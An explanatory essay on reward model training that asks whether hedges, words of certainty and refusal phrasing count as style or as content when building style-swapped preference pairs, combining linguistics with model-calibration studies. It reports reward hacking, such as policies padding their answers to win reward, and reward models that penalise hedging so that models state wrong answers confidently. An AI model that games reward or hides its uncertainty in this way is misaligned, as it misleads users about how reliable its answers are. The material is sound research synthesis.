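# Hedging, expressed confidence and refusal wording in reward model training: where style ends and content begins

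## What is a style-swapped preference pair?

A style-swapped preference pair is a piece of training data for a reward model, a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score that should be high when people would prefer the response. One response in the pair is a rewrite of the other, meant to change one stylistic attribute and nothing else, and a label marks one as better or both as equally good. Developers use reward model scores to train language models. A reward model learns from people's choices between responses, but it also learns whatever happens to go along with those choices. If the chosen responses tend to be longer or more heavily formatted, length and formatting start to raise the score themselves, and style-swapped pairs are meant to correct this.

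The idea is easy to accept for bullet points and bold type, but harder for hedges ("probably", "I'm not sure, but"), words of certainty and the phrasing of refusals. These take up only a few words and are easy to delete, yet deleting one can make an honest answer misleading.

### How comparisons turn into scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes a standard version of the training recipe. The researchers hired about 40 contractors to rank sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt. Each ranking can be split into preference pairs, which consist of two responses and a label for the better one. Nine responses yield 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so it makes sense to treat preferences as probabilistic.

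The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, supplies the probability. If the reward model gives response A the score r(A) and response B the score r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1, so the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning the comparison. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give A a 73% chance.

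Training adjusts the network to make the labels in the data as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the labeller's choice. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. In the second case, training narrows the gap between the scores and, after enough such pairs, reverses it.

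Developers then use the finished reward model to train the policy, the language model that users will eventually talk to. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the policy towards responses that score well. A policy heavily optimized for this score learns to produce responses that score high without being good, so Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The penalty slows this down but does not separate the features that make a response good from those that only raise its score.

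### Why length and formatting creep in

Across open preference datasets, the longer response is chosen in 56 to 63% of pairs, a figure that *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites from *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023). Responses with lists are chosen even more often. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a widely used training set and found that annotators picked the response with a list-like structure 65.5% of the time when the other had none.

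Suppose a reward model can detect only which of two responses is longer, and the longer one wins 60% of the comparisons in its training data. Its loss is lowest when it predicts a 60% chance that the longer response wins, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means scoring that response about 0.4 higher. Real reward models detect far more than length, but length is much easier to detect than accuracy. *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) shows why this difference matters in a simple linear case, where a predictor that sees the relevant feature only with noise puts some weight on an irrelevant feature correlated with it.

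A spurious attribute is a feature that is correlated with preferred responses in the data but does not make a response better. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) proved that, for a simplified class of models, such attributes gain weight in two ways. The attribute may be more common among chosen responses, or it may be correlated with a feature that does make responses better. For example, if careful writers also write longer responses, the model gives length some of the weight that should go to care. Both effects depend on the distribution the data come from, so collecting more data of the same kind removes neither.

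Training a policy on the scores magnifies the effect. In one setting that Singhal and colleagues studied, answers to open-ended questions grew from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments) on average. When the researchers compared answers of similar length, only 2% of the gain in reward remained; the rest came from the shift to longer answers. This was their most extreme case. In a set of technical questions, about half of the gain was unrelated to length. They also trained a policy with length as the only reward. Simulated judges preferred its answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, against 58% for the policy trained on the reward model.

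Newer reward models still have the problem. Wang and colleagues trained one on a public dataset and tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs correct with incorrect responses in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The reward model scored the correct response higher in 87.6% of pairs when the correct response had the richer style. When the incorrect response had the richer style, the figure fell to 42.4%, which is below chance.

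### Rewriting one attribute

To measure how much an attribute raises a reward model's scores, or to train that effect away, researchers need pairs of responses that differ only in that attribute. Natural pairs rarely do, because a long answer and a short one by different writers will also differ in facts, order and tone.

Human editors made the early versions of such data. Kaushik and colleagues describe a project in which editors reversed the verdict of a film review while changing as little else as possible, so a review of a horror film was still about a horror film. A classifier trained on both versions could no longer rely on treating "horror" as a negative word. Style-swapped pairs instead keep the substance and change the style, and a language model now does the editing. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave GPT-4o the instruction "Adjust the original answer so it's more structured, but change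 *nothing* else." In their example, a sentence saying that exercise brings better heart health, stronger bones and improved mood becomes a numbered list of the same three benefits.

Even there, "improved mood" has become "mood elevation". *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) shows that rewriters also make larger unwanted changes, such as correcting typos they weren't asked to fix.

### Tie labels and directional labels

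A tie label means that the two responses are equally good, and training treats it as two opposite labels, "A is better" and "B is better", each at half weight. With the earlier gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 for one label and 1.31 for the other, an average of 0.81. If the reward model scores both responses the same, the loss is 0.69 for each label, which is the lowest possible average. Training on the tie therefore brings the two scores closer together, and since the responses differ only in the swapped attribute, the reward model can close the gap only by giving that attribute less weight. A pair whose scores already match produces no update. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, therefore choose the ties on which the trained model's scores differ most.

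Moya, Semendinger and colleagues tested ties on a small language model that had to recommend hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, but two irrelevant attributes, lobby size and building age, also predicted the better hotel almost perfectly in the training data. The team trained the policy directly on the pairs, with the same form of loss but no separate reward model. Without ties, the model chose correctly 92% of the time when the pattern held and 64.2% of the time when the researchers reversed it. Adding ties raised accuracy on the reversed pattern to 86.7% and left accuracy on the original pattern at 92%. This large gain came in a setting where the irrelevant attributes were not in dispute, because the researchers had written the rule themselves.

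A directional label marks one response as better. If the plain version is always labelled the winner in style-swapped pairs, training can replace a bonus for lists with a penalty. Bharadwaj and colleagues used directional labels more carefully. They took pairs in which neither response had the unwanted attribute, rewrote the rejected response to add it, and kept the original winner, so the label still reflected a real difference in quality. This brought the reward models closer to human judgement on jargon and vagueness. On list structure, disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, a change within the margin of error but in the direction that overcorrection would produce.

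In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) set their labels so that the preferences for each style cancel out. In their data, the winner always has one style and the loser another, whether or not the loser is wrong. If two in five pairs differ in factual accuracy and the other three differ only in style, they reverse the labels on those three and give each a weight of two thirds. The two factual pairs then favor the original winner's style with a total weight of two, and the three reversed pairs favor the other style with the same total weight.

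A tie label reduces the weight on every attribute that differs between the two responses, including ones nobody has thought of, according to *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a LessWrong post on the hotel experiment and the theory behind it. This is an advantage over directional labels, which require somebody to name the attribute first. But if a rewrite has altered something that matters, the tie label trains the reward model to ignore that as well.

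### The condition behind a tie label

A tie label is correct only under a condition: once the question and the content of the answer are fixed, the true quality of the answer must not depend on the attribute. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, write it as a statement of independence,

R* ⊥ SP(A) | Q, C(A),

where R* is the true reward, Q the question, C(A) the attributes of answer A that determine its quality, and SP(A) its spurious attributes. In practice the test is to change the attribute, hold the rest still, and ask whether the answer has become any better or worse.

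Two responses might answer the question "What are the primary colours of light?" One reads "Red, green and blue." The other lists the same three colours as bullet points. A reader learns the same thing from both, equally fast, and can check both equally well, so the condition holds and a tie label is right.

But it holds for that question, not for bullet points in general. Numbered steps help a cook follow a twelve-stage recipe. When Bharadwaj and colleagues showed people prose and list versions of the same answers, people favoured the lists about as often as the reward models did. That preference may be partly habit and partly real convenience, and we can't separate the two from the votes alone. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) make the general point that if every labeller responds to a spurious factor, we can't tell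 it from a genuine one by looking at their choices. Somebody has to decide what counts as quality before the labelling starts.

Lists of surface attributes have meanwhile grown. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers attributes that a program can count, including characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type. *DynaCF* (2026) also includes tone and "template-like expressions" among the surface properties that a rewrite should neutralise. "I'm not sure, but" and "I can't help with that" could easily be classed as tone or as template-like expressions.

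Suppose a lorry driver asks about a bridge, and the style-swapped responses are "The bridge is safe" and "The bridge is probably safe." If an engineer inspected the bridge last week and found it safe, the hedge may send the driver on a pointless detour. If nobody has checked it since the flood, the unhedged response is overconfident. Which response is better depends on the evidence about the bridge, which neither response includes. Labelling the pair a tie would train the reward model to score the two sentences alike whatever the state of the bridge. The label might do no harm in a given case, because some writers add "probably" out of habit and some readers skip over it.

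Changing how confident an answer sounds can affect calibration, the match between expressed confidence and how often the speaker is right. If a speaker claims to be 80% sure of each of 100 answers and 80 turn out to be right, the speaker is well calibrated. The speaker is overconfident if only 60 are right and underconfident if 95 are. If a rewriter removes the "80% sure" from the well-calibrated speaker's 100 answers, they all sound firmer, including the 20 that are wrong. A labeller who compares one answer with its rewrite can't notice this, because calibration is a property of a whole set of answers and a preference pair contains a single case.

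Refusals raise a similar doubt. A user asks for the largest safe dose of a sleeping pill, and the response is "I won't give a maximum dose for this drug." A rewriter told to soften the tone produces "Doses vary from person to person, so it is best to follow the label." Neither response contains a number. The first makes it clear that something is missing, so the user can ask a pharmacist. The second is friendlier and mentions the label, where the number may be printed, but a user could mistake it for the whole answer. People could reasonably disagree about which is better, but few would say the two differ only in tone. But adding "Sorry," to the start of the first response probably does meet the condition.

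So the same kind of edit can change the quality of one answer but not another. When does changing the hedging, expressed confidence or refusal wording affect a response's quality, and what should the label be when it does?

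## Do hedges and words of certainty change what an answer says?

The word "hedge" entered linguistics as a name for words that change a claim. George Lakoff's *Hedges* (1973) used it for words "whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy" and gave sentences a degree of truth between 0 and 1. By Lakoff's rough estimate, a man of 5 feet 11 inches is tall to degree 0.8 and very tall to degree 0.5. "Sort of" raises the value for men of middling height but cuts it sharply for tall men, because someone who is really tall isn't sort of tall. Lakoff also counts "A robin is a bird" as true but "A robin is sort of a bird" as false, while "A chicken is sort of a bird" is true or close to it. Since adding "sort of" can make a true sentence false, it is part of what the sentence says.

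Lakoff's long list of hedges includes "technically", "roughly" and even "very", but not "probably" or "I think". He discusses "I suppose", "I guess" and "I think" only near the end, where he credits the linguist Robin Lakoff with observing that they produce a hedged assertion, and leaves them for others to investigate. Yet these hedges cause most of the trouble in a language model's answers.

### Approximators and shields

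Prince, Frader and Bosk (1982), in *On hedging in physician-physician discourse*, studied doctors talking to each other in a paediatric intensive-care unit. Much of the uncertainty they found was about the medicine itself, not only the emotional and ethical side of the work. The philosopher Peter van Elswyk, in *Hedged testimony*, cites their study for a rate of one hedge every fifteen seconds.

They divided hedges into approximators, which change the claim, and shields, which change how committed the speaker is to it. Viadrina's *Hedging*, a research overview from a German university, gives their examples. "His feet were sort of blue" contains an approximator, because it describes a different colour from plain blue. "I think his feet were blue" contains a shield, because the colour is the same but the speaker is less committed to the claim.

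A nurse reporting a child's temperature could say "It's about 40" or "I think it's 40." If the thermometer showed 39.8 degrees, "It's about 40" is true. A nurse who says "I think it's 40" gives a slightly wrong number but warns the doctor that it may be wrong. If the thermometer showed 37, "It's about 40" is false, but "I think it's 40" could still be an honest report from a nurse who misremembered.

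Gribanova and Gaidukova's *Hedging in different types of discourse* applies the scheme's finer divisions to interviews and political speeches. Approximators include rounders, such as "about", and adaptors, such as "sort of", which let a word apply to an unusual case. Shields include plausibility shields, such as "I think", and attribution shields, such as "according to her mother". An attribution shield also gives the listener a source to check, so deleting it removes that source as well as the signal of how confident the speaker is.

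The linguist John Skelton objected that the distinction holds only for sentences in the abstract, not in actual use. The nurse might say "about 40" because the reading was 39.8, or because she only glanced at the thermometer. Viadrina's overview agrees with him. But even if listeners can't always tell the two kinds of hedge apart, the distinction matters to anyone rewriting an answer, because deleting an approximator can introduce a factual error, while deleting a shield leaves the facts unchanged. That is why EMBER, a test of AI judges, can rest on the premise that epistemic markers don't affect an answer's correctness.

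### Is "probably" part of the claim?

"Probably" and "might" are harder to classify. Benton and van Elswyk show in *Hedged Assertion* that "probably" can either hedge an answer or be part of it, depending on the question. If someone asks who left the party and is told "Jane probably left the party", a third person who replies "That's false" means that Jane didn't leave. If the question is instead "Who probably left the party?", the answer can be the same, but "That's false" now means that Jane is unlikely to have left.

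The same thing happens when a user asks a language model how likely a drug is to cause drowsiness. In the answer "It probably will", the word "probably" gives the likelihood, so a rewriter who deletes it removes the information the user asked for.

Some linguists treat hedges and words of certainty as comments on a claim. Benton and van Elswyk quote a standard English grammar, by Rodney Huddleston and Geoffrey Pullum, that describes modal words of this kind as expressing the speaker's assessment of a proposition or commitment to it. A difficulty for this view is that the words also appear where nobody is asserting the proposition. "If the drug is probably unsafe, ask for another" doesn't claim that the drug is unsafe, so "probably" has no assertion to weaken, but deleting it still changes the advice.

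The main alternative treats these words as part of the proposition. On the linguist Angelika Kratzer's account, "It is possible that the drug is safe" is true if the drug is safe in at least one of the situations that the evidence leaves open, and "It must be safe" is true if it is safe in all of them. This account handles the "if" sentence well but has more trouble with "Jane probably left." People who saw Jane in the kitchen call that sentence false, but they would have no reason to if it were only a claim about the evidence, which may well have pointed to her leaving. The philosopher Sarah Moss proposes that the content can itself be a probability, so that to assert that something is probably so is to instruct the listener to give it a probability above 0.5. Ifantidou (1994), in *Evidentials and Relevance*, rejects the older accounts of "I think" and "obviously" on other grounds and explains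 these expressions through relevance theory, a general theory of how listeners work out what a speaker means.

The dispute is unresolved, but it matters less for preference data than it might seem to, because "probably" is more than a matter of style on all three accounts. Deleting it changes the proposition on one account, the probability that the listener should adopt on another, and the speaker's commitment on the third.

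### Hedging as a weaker commitment

To explain how a hedge makes a speaker less committed, Benton and van Elswyk start from the knowledge norm, a much-debated rule that one must assert something only if one knows it. Part of the case for the rule is how certain sentences sound. "Jane left the party, but I don't know that she did" is close to a contradiction, while "Maybe Jane left the party, but I don't know" is fine. If the speaker claims knowledge instead, the plain statement is fine and the hedged one, "Maybe Jane left the party, and I know this", is odd. So a speaker who makes a plain statement implies that she knows it, and a hedge removes that implication. If Jane is in fact still at the party, someone who said flatly that she had left was wrong and can expect to be told so, while someone who said "I think she left" has to answer only for having thought so.

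Van Elswyk turns this into a rule for both hedged and plain statements, called the positional norm. Under this norm, you should use a sentence only if you are in the epistemic position it signals. A plain statement requires knowledge, "I think" requires that you think so, and "probably" requires that the thing be probable for you. Stating a guess plainly breaks the rule because it signals a stronger position than you have. Saying "I believe" when you know something doesn't break the rule, because you also believe what you know, but it can still mislead.

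A listener who relies only on a speaker's testimony is entitled to a position no stronger than the one the speaker signalled. A driver who is told only "It is possible that the bridge is safe" isn't entitled to believe that it is safe. A listener with other evidence can take a stronger position. For example, if she knows that a colleague says "probably" even about things he knows, she can discount the word.

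Van Elswyk also asks what would happen if people couldn't hedge. A speaker who did not know something would have to stay silent or pretend to know it. Silence would deprive the listener of useful but uncertain information, and pretending would pass it on without a warning. A language model trained not to hedge would likewise have to refuse to answer or state its guess plainly, as if it knew.

Not everyone accepts the knowledge norm. Some philosophers require only reasonable belief for a proper assertion, and others think that asserting something means undertaking to defend it, whatever the speaker knows. Benton and van Elswyk doubt that this second view can explain why revealing a weak epistemic position should reduce a speaker's responsibility. The choice of norm changes when a speaker should start hedging, but hedges still serve a purpose under any norm that sets such a threshold.

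This may not carry over to language models. On van Elswyk's account, listeners can rely on hedges because speakers follow social norms, which they do because they have internalised them, dislike blame and have reputations to protect. Social pressure can't make a language model hedge properly. But users presumably read its sentences by the ordinary conventions of English, so a plain statement will still look like a claim to know. For the model's hedges to deserve the trust that people's hedges get, training has to teach it when to hedge, and a reward model that gives "safe" and "probably safe" the same score can't do that.

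If a plain statement already signals knowledge, adding "definitely" changes it less than adding "probably" does. But stronger commitment also brings more scrutiny when the speaker is wrong, as *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) notes in its survey of how people and language models express uncertainty. In the experiments it cites, confident speakers seemed persuasive at first but lost credibility when they proved inaccurate, while trust in hedged statements was more resilient. Some words that look certain also weaken a statement. "It must be safe" suggests that the speaker has worked it out but hasn't checked, and "Surely it's safe" almost invites contradiction. A program that treats every such word as a strengthener would wrongly rate both as more certain than "It's safe."

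### The same thing said differently

Sociolinguists met a version of the tie-label problem decades ago. They study sociolinguistic variables. *The Sociolinguistic Variable*, by Hoenisch, follows the linguist Ralph Fasold in defining such a variable as a set of alternative ways of saying the same thing, where the choice between them has social significance. The classic cases involve pronunciation. Some New Yorkers pronounce the "r" in "fourth floor" and others drop it, which may reveal something about the speaker's class, but the phrase means the same thing either way.

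Researchers then began to apply the method to grammar and vocabulary, for instance by comparing active and passive sentences. In 1978 the linguist Beatriz Lavandera objected to this extension. Dropping an "r" can't change what a sentence means, because an "r" has no meaning of its own. Words and grammatical constructions do have meanings, so a researcher who treats two of them as equivalent has to show that they are. Lavandera suggested requiring only that the alternatives be functionally comparable, which roughly means that they serve the same purpose in a conversation.

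"Safe" and "probably safe" could pass this weaker requirement, since either can answer the question "Is it safe?" That makes them reasonable to compare, but it isn't enough to justify a tie label, which means that they are equally good answers. Under Lavandera's objection, whoever wants the tie has to show that they are.

### Hedging to be polite

Many hedges, though, have little to do with doubt. The best-known account, by Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, explains politeness as a way of saving the listener's or the speaker's face. It places hedges mainly in negative politeness, the kind that avoids imposing on people. Ulmer and colleagues give the example "You might have misunderstood this paragraph," which a speaker may say while being quite sure that you did. People also hedge more when they talk to a manager, a teacher or a parent, and it seems unlikely that this is because they know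 less. Viadrina's overview reports that the linguist Janet Holmes found women using hedges to show solidarity with the listener rather than to express uncertainty.

If a hedge only makes an answer more polite, deleting it changes the tone but not the information. In a related distinction for language models, Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, separates genuine epistemic markers, which point to evidence or limit a claim, from "performed hesitancy", which sounds uncertain but does neither, such as remarks about how complex an issue is. Performed hesitancy was twice as dense in 75 essays by language models as in 150 by people. However, the models were instructed, among other things, to engage honestly with uncertainty, which may have produced some of it.

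Recent experimental evidence supports the case for hedging as good manners. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) studied conversational receptiveness, a way of talking that shows willingness to engage with an opposing view, in part by hedging one's claims. They had a language model write more receptive versions of replies from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The rewrites kept the verdict in 97.9% of cases. In an experiment with 200 participants, receptive rewrites of human comments scored 1.5 points higher on a seven-point quality scale. For replies originally written by language models, the gain was only 0.13 points.

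This shows that an answer can become much more pleasant to read and still reach the same verdict. It is weaker evidence that the hedges are only style. The rewrites also acknowledged the other person's view, stressed points of agreement and used more positive wording, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the hedges contributed. Reaching the same verdict is also a loose test of whether the content stayed the same, because "You were wrong" and "I think you may have been wrong" both find against the person, but with different degrees of confidence. That difference may not matter much for a question about manners, but it could for one about a drug interaction.

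A single hedge such as "may" can state a claim precisely, protect the writer and show politeness all at once, and the reader has to guess how much of each is intended. *Prudence, precision, and politeness* identifies three main functions of hedges in academic writing, one of which is to state a claim with the right degree of precision, as when a scientist writes that X "may cause" Y. Salager-Meyer's *I Think That Perhaps You Should* likewise presents the view that hedges accurately report certainty alongside views that stress self-protection and politeness.

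People's guesses about what a hedge means affect how they understand risks. In studies that Ulmer and colleagues review, people used and interpreted "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. In one experiment, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, although the two were equally common. A natural explanation is that they heard the hedge partly as a tactful way of breaking bad news and corrected for it. A patient who does this will overestimate the danger if the doctor really is unsure.

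### Four tests and a medical answer

Wording alone doesn't show whether a hedge changes what an answer says, so it helps to ask what would follow from adding or deleting the hedge. Four tests cover most cases.

The denial test comes from Benton and van Elswyk's party example. If a listener can reject the added words while leaving the rest alone, those words are part of what the speaker has claimed. In the blame test, we suppose that the answer turned out to be wrong and check whether the added words give the speaker more or less to answer for. In the bet test, we check whether they would change the odds accepted by a listener with nothing else to go on. For example, if a ticket pays £100 when two medicines are safe together, a listener might pay £95 for it after hearing "They are safe" and £75 after hearing "They are probably safe."

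The action test asks whether the reader would do anything differently, and the answer can differ from that of the bet test. Take a reader who values the relief from a painkiller at 1 and the harm from a bad reaction at 19. If p is the probability that the painkiller is safe, taking it is worthwhile when

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 19 > 0,

which means when p is above 95%. A word that lowers the reader's estimate from 99% to 97% changes the bet and nothing else. One that lowers it from 97% to 90% sends the reader to the pharmacist.

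The table applies the tests to six answers to the question "Is it safe to take these two medicines together?" It compares each answer with the plain one in the top row. The entries are judgements about how an ordinary reader would understand the words, not experimental results.

| Answer | Can a listener deny the added words? | What if the answer was wrong? | Would it change a bet? | Would it change what the reader does next? |
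|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The combination is safe." | Nothing added | Full responsibility for the claim | Starting point | Probably takes both |
| "The combination is definitely safe." | Yes: "Not definitely" | More blame | Perhaps slightly, upwards | May not bother with the leaflet |
| "The combination is safe for most people." | Yes: "No, for everybody" | One bad reaction doesn't prove it wrong | Yes, downwards | May ask who the exceptions are |
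| "The combination is probably safe." | Not easily: "That's false" denies the safety | Less blame | Yes, downwards | May ask a pharmacist first |
| "I think the combination is safe." | Not easily: "That's false" denies the safety | Less blame | Yes, unless it sounds like politeness | May ask a pharmacist first |
| "As an AI, I am not a doctor, but the combination is safe." | Yes, but the safety claim still stands | Little change: the claim has no hedge | No, if the reader knows it is an AI | Usually not |

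Only the answer "Safe for most people" in the table makes a different claim about the medicines themselves, because "for most people" is an approximator. A rewriter who cut that phrase for brevity could turn a true answer into a false one.

The disclaimer about being an AI is the closest of the six to pure style, though it looks the most cautious. It resembles phrases that van Elswyk refuses to count as hedges, such as "Don't hold me to this, but". Speakers use these to try to reduce their responsibility for a claim while still signalling that they know it to be true. The answer that follows the disclaimer therefore claims just as much as the plain one. The disclaimer does add content for readers who don't realise that they are talking to a machine, or who assume that it has medical authority. For them, "I am not a doctor" is new information about the source's competence, and it could lead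 them to consult someone better qualified. For everyone else, a tie between the answers with and without the disclaimer seems defensible.

These cases also show that the denial test alone can't settle whether a phrase is style or content. A listener can't easily deny "I think", which makes it look like style, yet it can lower the amount a reader would bet on the answer and lead them to check with a pharmacist. "I am not a doctor" is easy to deny but usually changes neither the bet nor what the reader does next. Those two effects are better guides for choosing a label. They depend on how readers interpret the words and on whether a language model is more likely to be wrong when it says "probably", and analyzing the sentence can't establish either.

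## Do language models' hedges tell readers anything?

When a colleague says "probably", we assume she has a reason to. A language model might instead use the word as often in right answers as in wrong ones. Its hedges would then carry no information, and a reward model could learn to ignore them without losing anything. This objection could hold even if linguists are right about hedges between people. If it does, even "safe" and "probably safe" could carry a tie label when a model wrote them.

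### How often hedges fall on wrong answers

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, measured the hedges that models produce without being asked. They registered their hypotheses in advance, then put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and told them to answer accurately and concisely. Each question came in a full version and a version with the key detail removed. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

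Two raters marked the answers as right or wrong and sorted their wording into three levels. They counted "I think" and "might" as hedged and "definitely" as assertive. The middle level covered everything else, including plain answers with no words of doubt or certainty. Replies that only declined or asked for the missing detail didn't count as answers.

The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Readers can see whether an answer is hedged but not whether it is right, so the error rates of hedged and unhedged answers are more useful to them. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%.

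The study measures the strength of this signal by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly drawn wrong answer is worded more hesitantly than a randomly drawn right one, with ties counting as half. Hedges placed at random would score 0.5, and hedges on all the wrong answers and none of the right ones would score 1. If we ignore the rare assertive answers, the percentages above imply that only the wrong answer has a hedge in 22% of draws, only the right answer has one in 8%, and the two tie in the remaining 70%. Adding half of the ties to the 22% gives 57%, or an AUROC of 0.57. The study's own figure, which uses all three levels of wording, is 0.56.

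Much of the reason the score is so close to 0.5 is that hedges are rare, so it understates how useful a hedge is when one appears. The study's error rates imply that about 44% of all the answers were wrong, compared with 64% of those with a hedge and 40% of those without. A hedge is therefore a fairly useful warning, but its absence gives readers hardly any reassurance.

Hedges gave readers little warning when the shortened questions left out a key detail. The models asked for the detail or declined about a third of the time and otherwise guessed. The error rate among their answers rose from 39.1% to 52.0%, but the share of wrong answers that contained a hedge rose only from 22.3% to 27.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. A model that has to guess which chief the user means has an obvious reason to say so, but only 27 of 471 answers stated the assumption or noted that something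 was missing.

The study probably makes hedging look rarer than it is. Its middle level included words such as "likely" and "generally", so some of the "unhedged" errors had a mild hedge, and the instruction to be concise may have discouraged hedging. The raters also agreed poorly about wording at first, so they reread the definitions and scored it again. The share of wrong answers left unhedged was 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B but 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super.

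In a separate test, accuracy fell much more steeply as the wording became less confident. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) took claims that two models made from their own knowledge and grouped them by how confidently they were worded. When a Qwen model wrote "I am confident" or "certainly", it was right 79.9% of the time. The figure was 41.7% for "I believe" or "likely" and 28.3% for "not sure" or "possibly". A Llama model showed the same order. But the Qwen model used no such words in 67% of its answers, and 58.7% of those were right.

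### Does "probably" keep its meaning?

A model could have odd hedging habits and still be useful, as long as the habits were stable. If its "probably" answers were right 90% of the time whatever the subject, a regular user could learn to read "probably" as a 90% chance of being right.

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, looked for this kind of stability. They asked seven models to use epistemic markers (hedges, or strengtheners such as "certainly") in their answers to seven sets of questions, then calculated how often answers with each marker were right. On one set of yes-or-no questions, GPT-4o wrote "fairly certain" 31 times and was right in 20 of those answers (65%).

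They then checked how well such figures predicted accuracy on new questions. The average error was about 8 percentage points within the same dataset and about 18 across datasets. The order of the markers also varied widely between datasets, with an average rank correlation of 0.21, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 would mean unrelated ones.

When a model used a given marker, such as "probably", the accuracy of its answers also tended to rise and fall with its accuracy on the whole dataset. The models seem to have used their markers in much the same way on hard questions as on easy ones, and to have been wrong more often on the hard ones. A well-calibrated model would use "probably" more often on a harder dataset, and those answers would be right as often as on an easier one. For more accurate models, the accuracy associated with each marker varied less across datasets, which is encouraging,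 though seven models are a small sample for a trend.

In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026), Liu and Cohan ran a similar test on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using 11 datasets. They compared markers with the model's internal confidence instead of its accuracy. They estimated that confidence by sampling more answers to the same question and counting how many contradicted the original. A model that makes the same mistake every time counts as confident, so this test can't show whether a hedge warns of an error.

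For most of the 13 models, the order of the markers was fairly consistent across datasets, with correlations of 0.68 or more. But the test also counted the absence of a hedge as a marker, which accounted for much of the consistency. Without it, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, although it held up for a few models, such as the small Qwen3-1.7B. Most models are therefore more consistent about whether to hedge than about which hedge to use. In preference data, this makes a much better case for distinguishing "safe" from "probably safe" than for distinguishing "probably safe" from "likely safe".

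Models may hedge poorly partly because they have trouble choosing the words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated forecasts, so the models didn't have to judge their own knowledge. They only had to pick a phrase such as "very likely" or "about as likely as not" from a list. The models usually picked the same phrase when they saw the same forecast again, but they didn't reliably pick stronger phrases for higher probabilities. They did worse when they had to describe how uncertain a forecast was. Supplying the summary statistics in the prompt didn't solve the problem. Most of the models were small, but the nine included GPT-5.4.

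Even a hedge that a model uses consistently can mislead readers who interpret it differently. Kejriwal (2026) reports in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* that chatbots use "likely" for a probability of about 80%, while people take it to mean about 65%. A reader who assumes the ordinary meaning would trust such an answer too little.

### What readers do with a hedge

For *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues showed 25 people obscure questions about capital cities. With each question, participants saw only the opening of an answer from an AI called Marvin, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later. They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed confidence, and also when it expressed neither confidence nor doubt. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look the answer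 up about 90% of the time.

People in this experiment read a plain answer as a confident one, but two in five unhedged answers in the later study, *Wrong with Confidence*, were wrong. The models that Zhou and colleagues tested were also often wrong when they expressed confidence explicitly. When asked to add markers to their answers to four-option questions, they were right 53% of the time with strengtheners and 32% with hedges.

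In a second set of experiments, new groups of 25 played 50 rounds and saw after each one whether they had chosen well. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking up the answer scored nothing. Marvin was wrong half the time, so a player who always relied on it would finish with zero. When Marvin hedged all of its wrong answers and none of its right ones, players made the right choice 97% of the time.

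The researchers then made Marvin's wording temporarily unreliable. For one group, Marvin gave five wrong answers with strengtheners during the first 20 rounds. Those players chose correctly 76% of the time in the early rounds and only 86% later, although Marvin's wording had become reliable again. Another group saw five right answers with needless hedges and scored 66% early on but 98% later. Confident errors thus reduced later accuracy more than needless hedges did. Yet reward models tend to discourage hedging, and one that the same team tested gave hedged answers the lowest scores.

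These players had almost nothing except the wording to go on, unlike most people who use a chatbot. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran a larger experiment in which 404 participants answered medical questions. First-person hedges made participants less likely to agree with the model and more accurate in their own answers. They still accepted some wrong answers, but fewer. By contrast, in another experiment, people who read a model's default answers could not tell which ones were reliable, according to an account from UC Irvine (2025).

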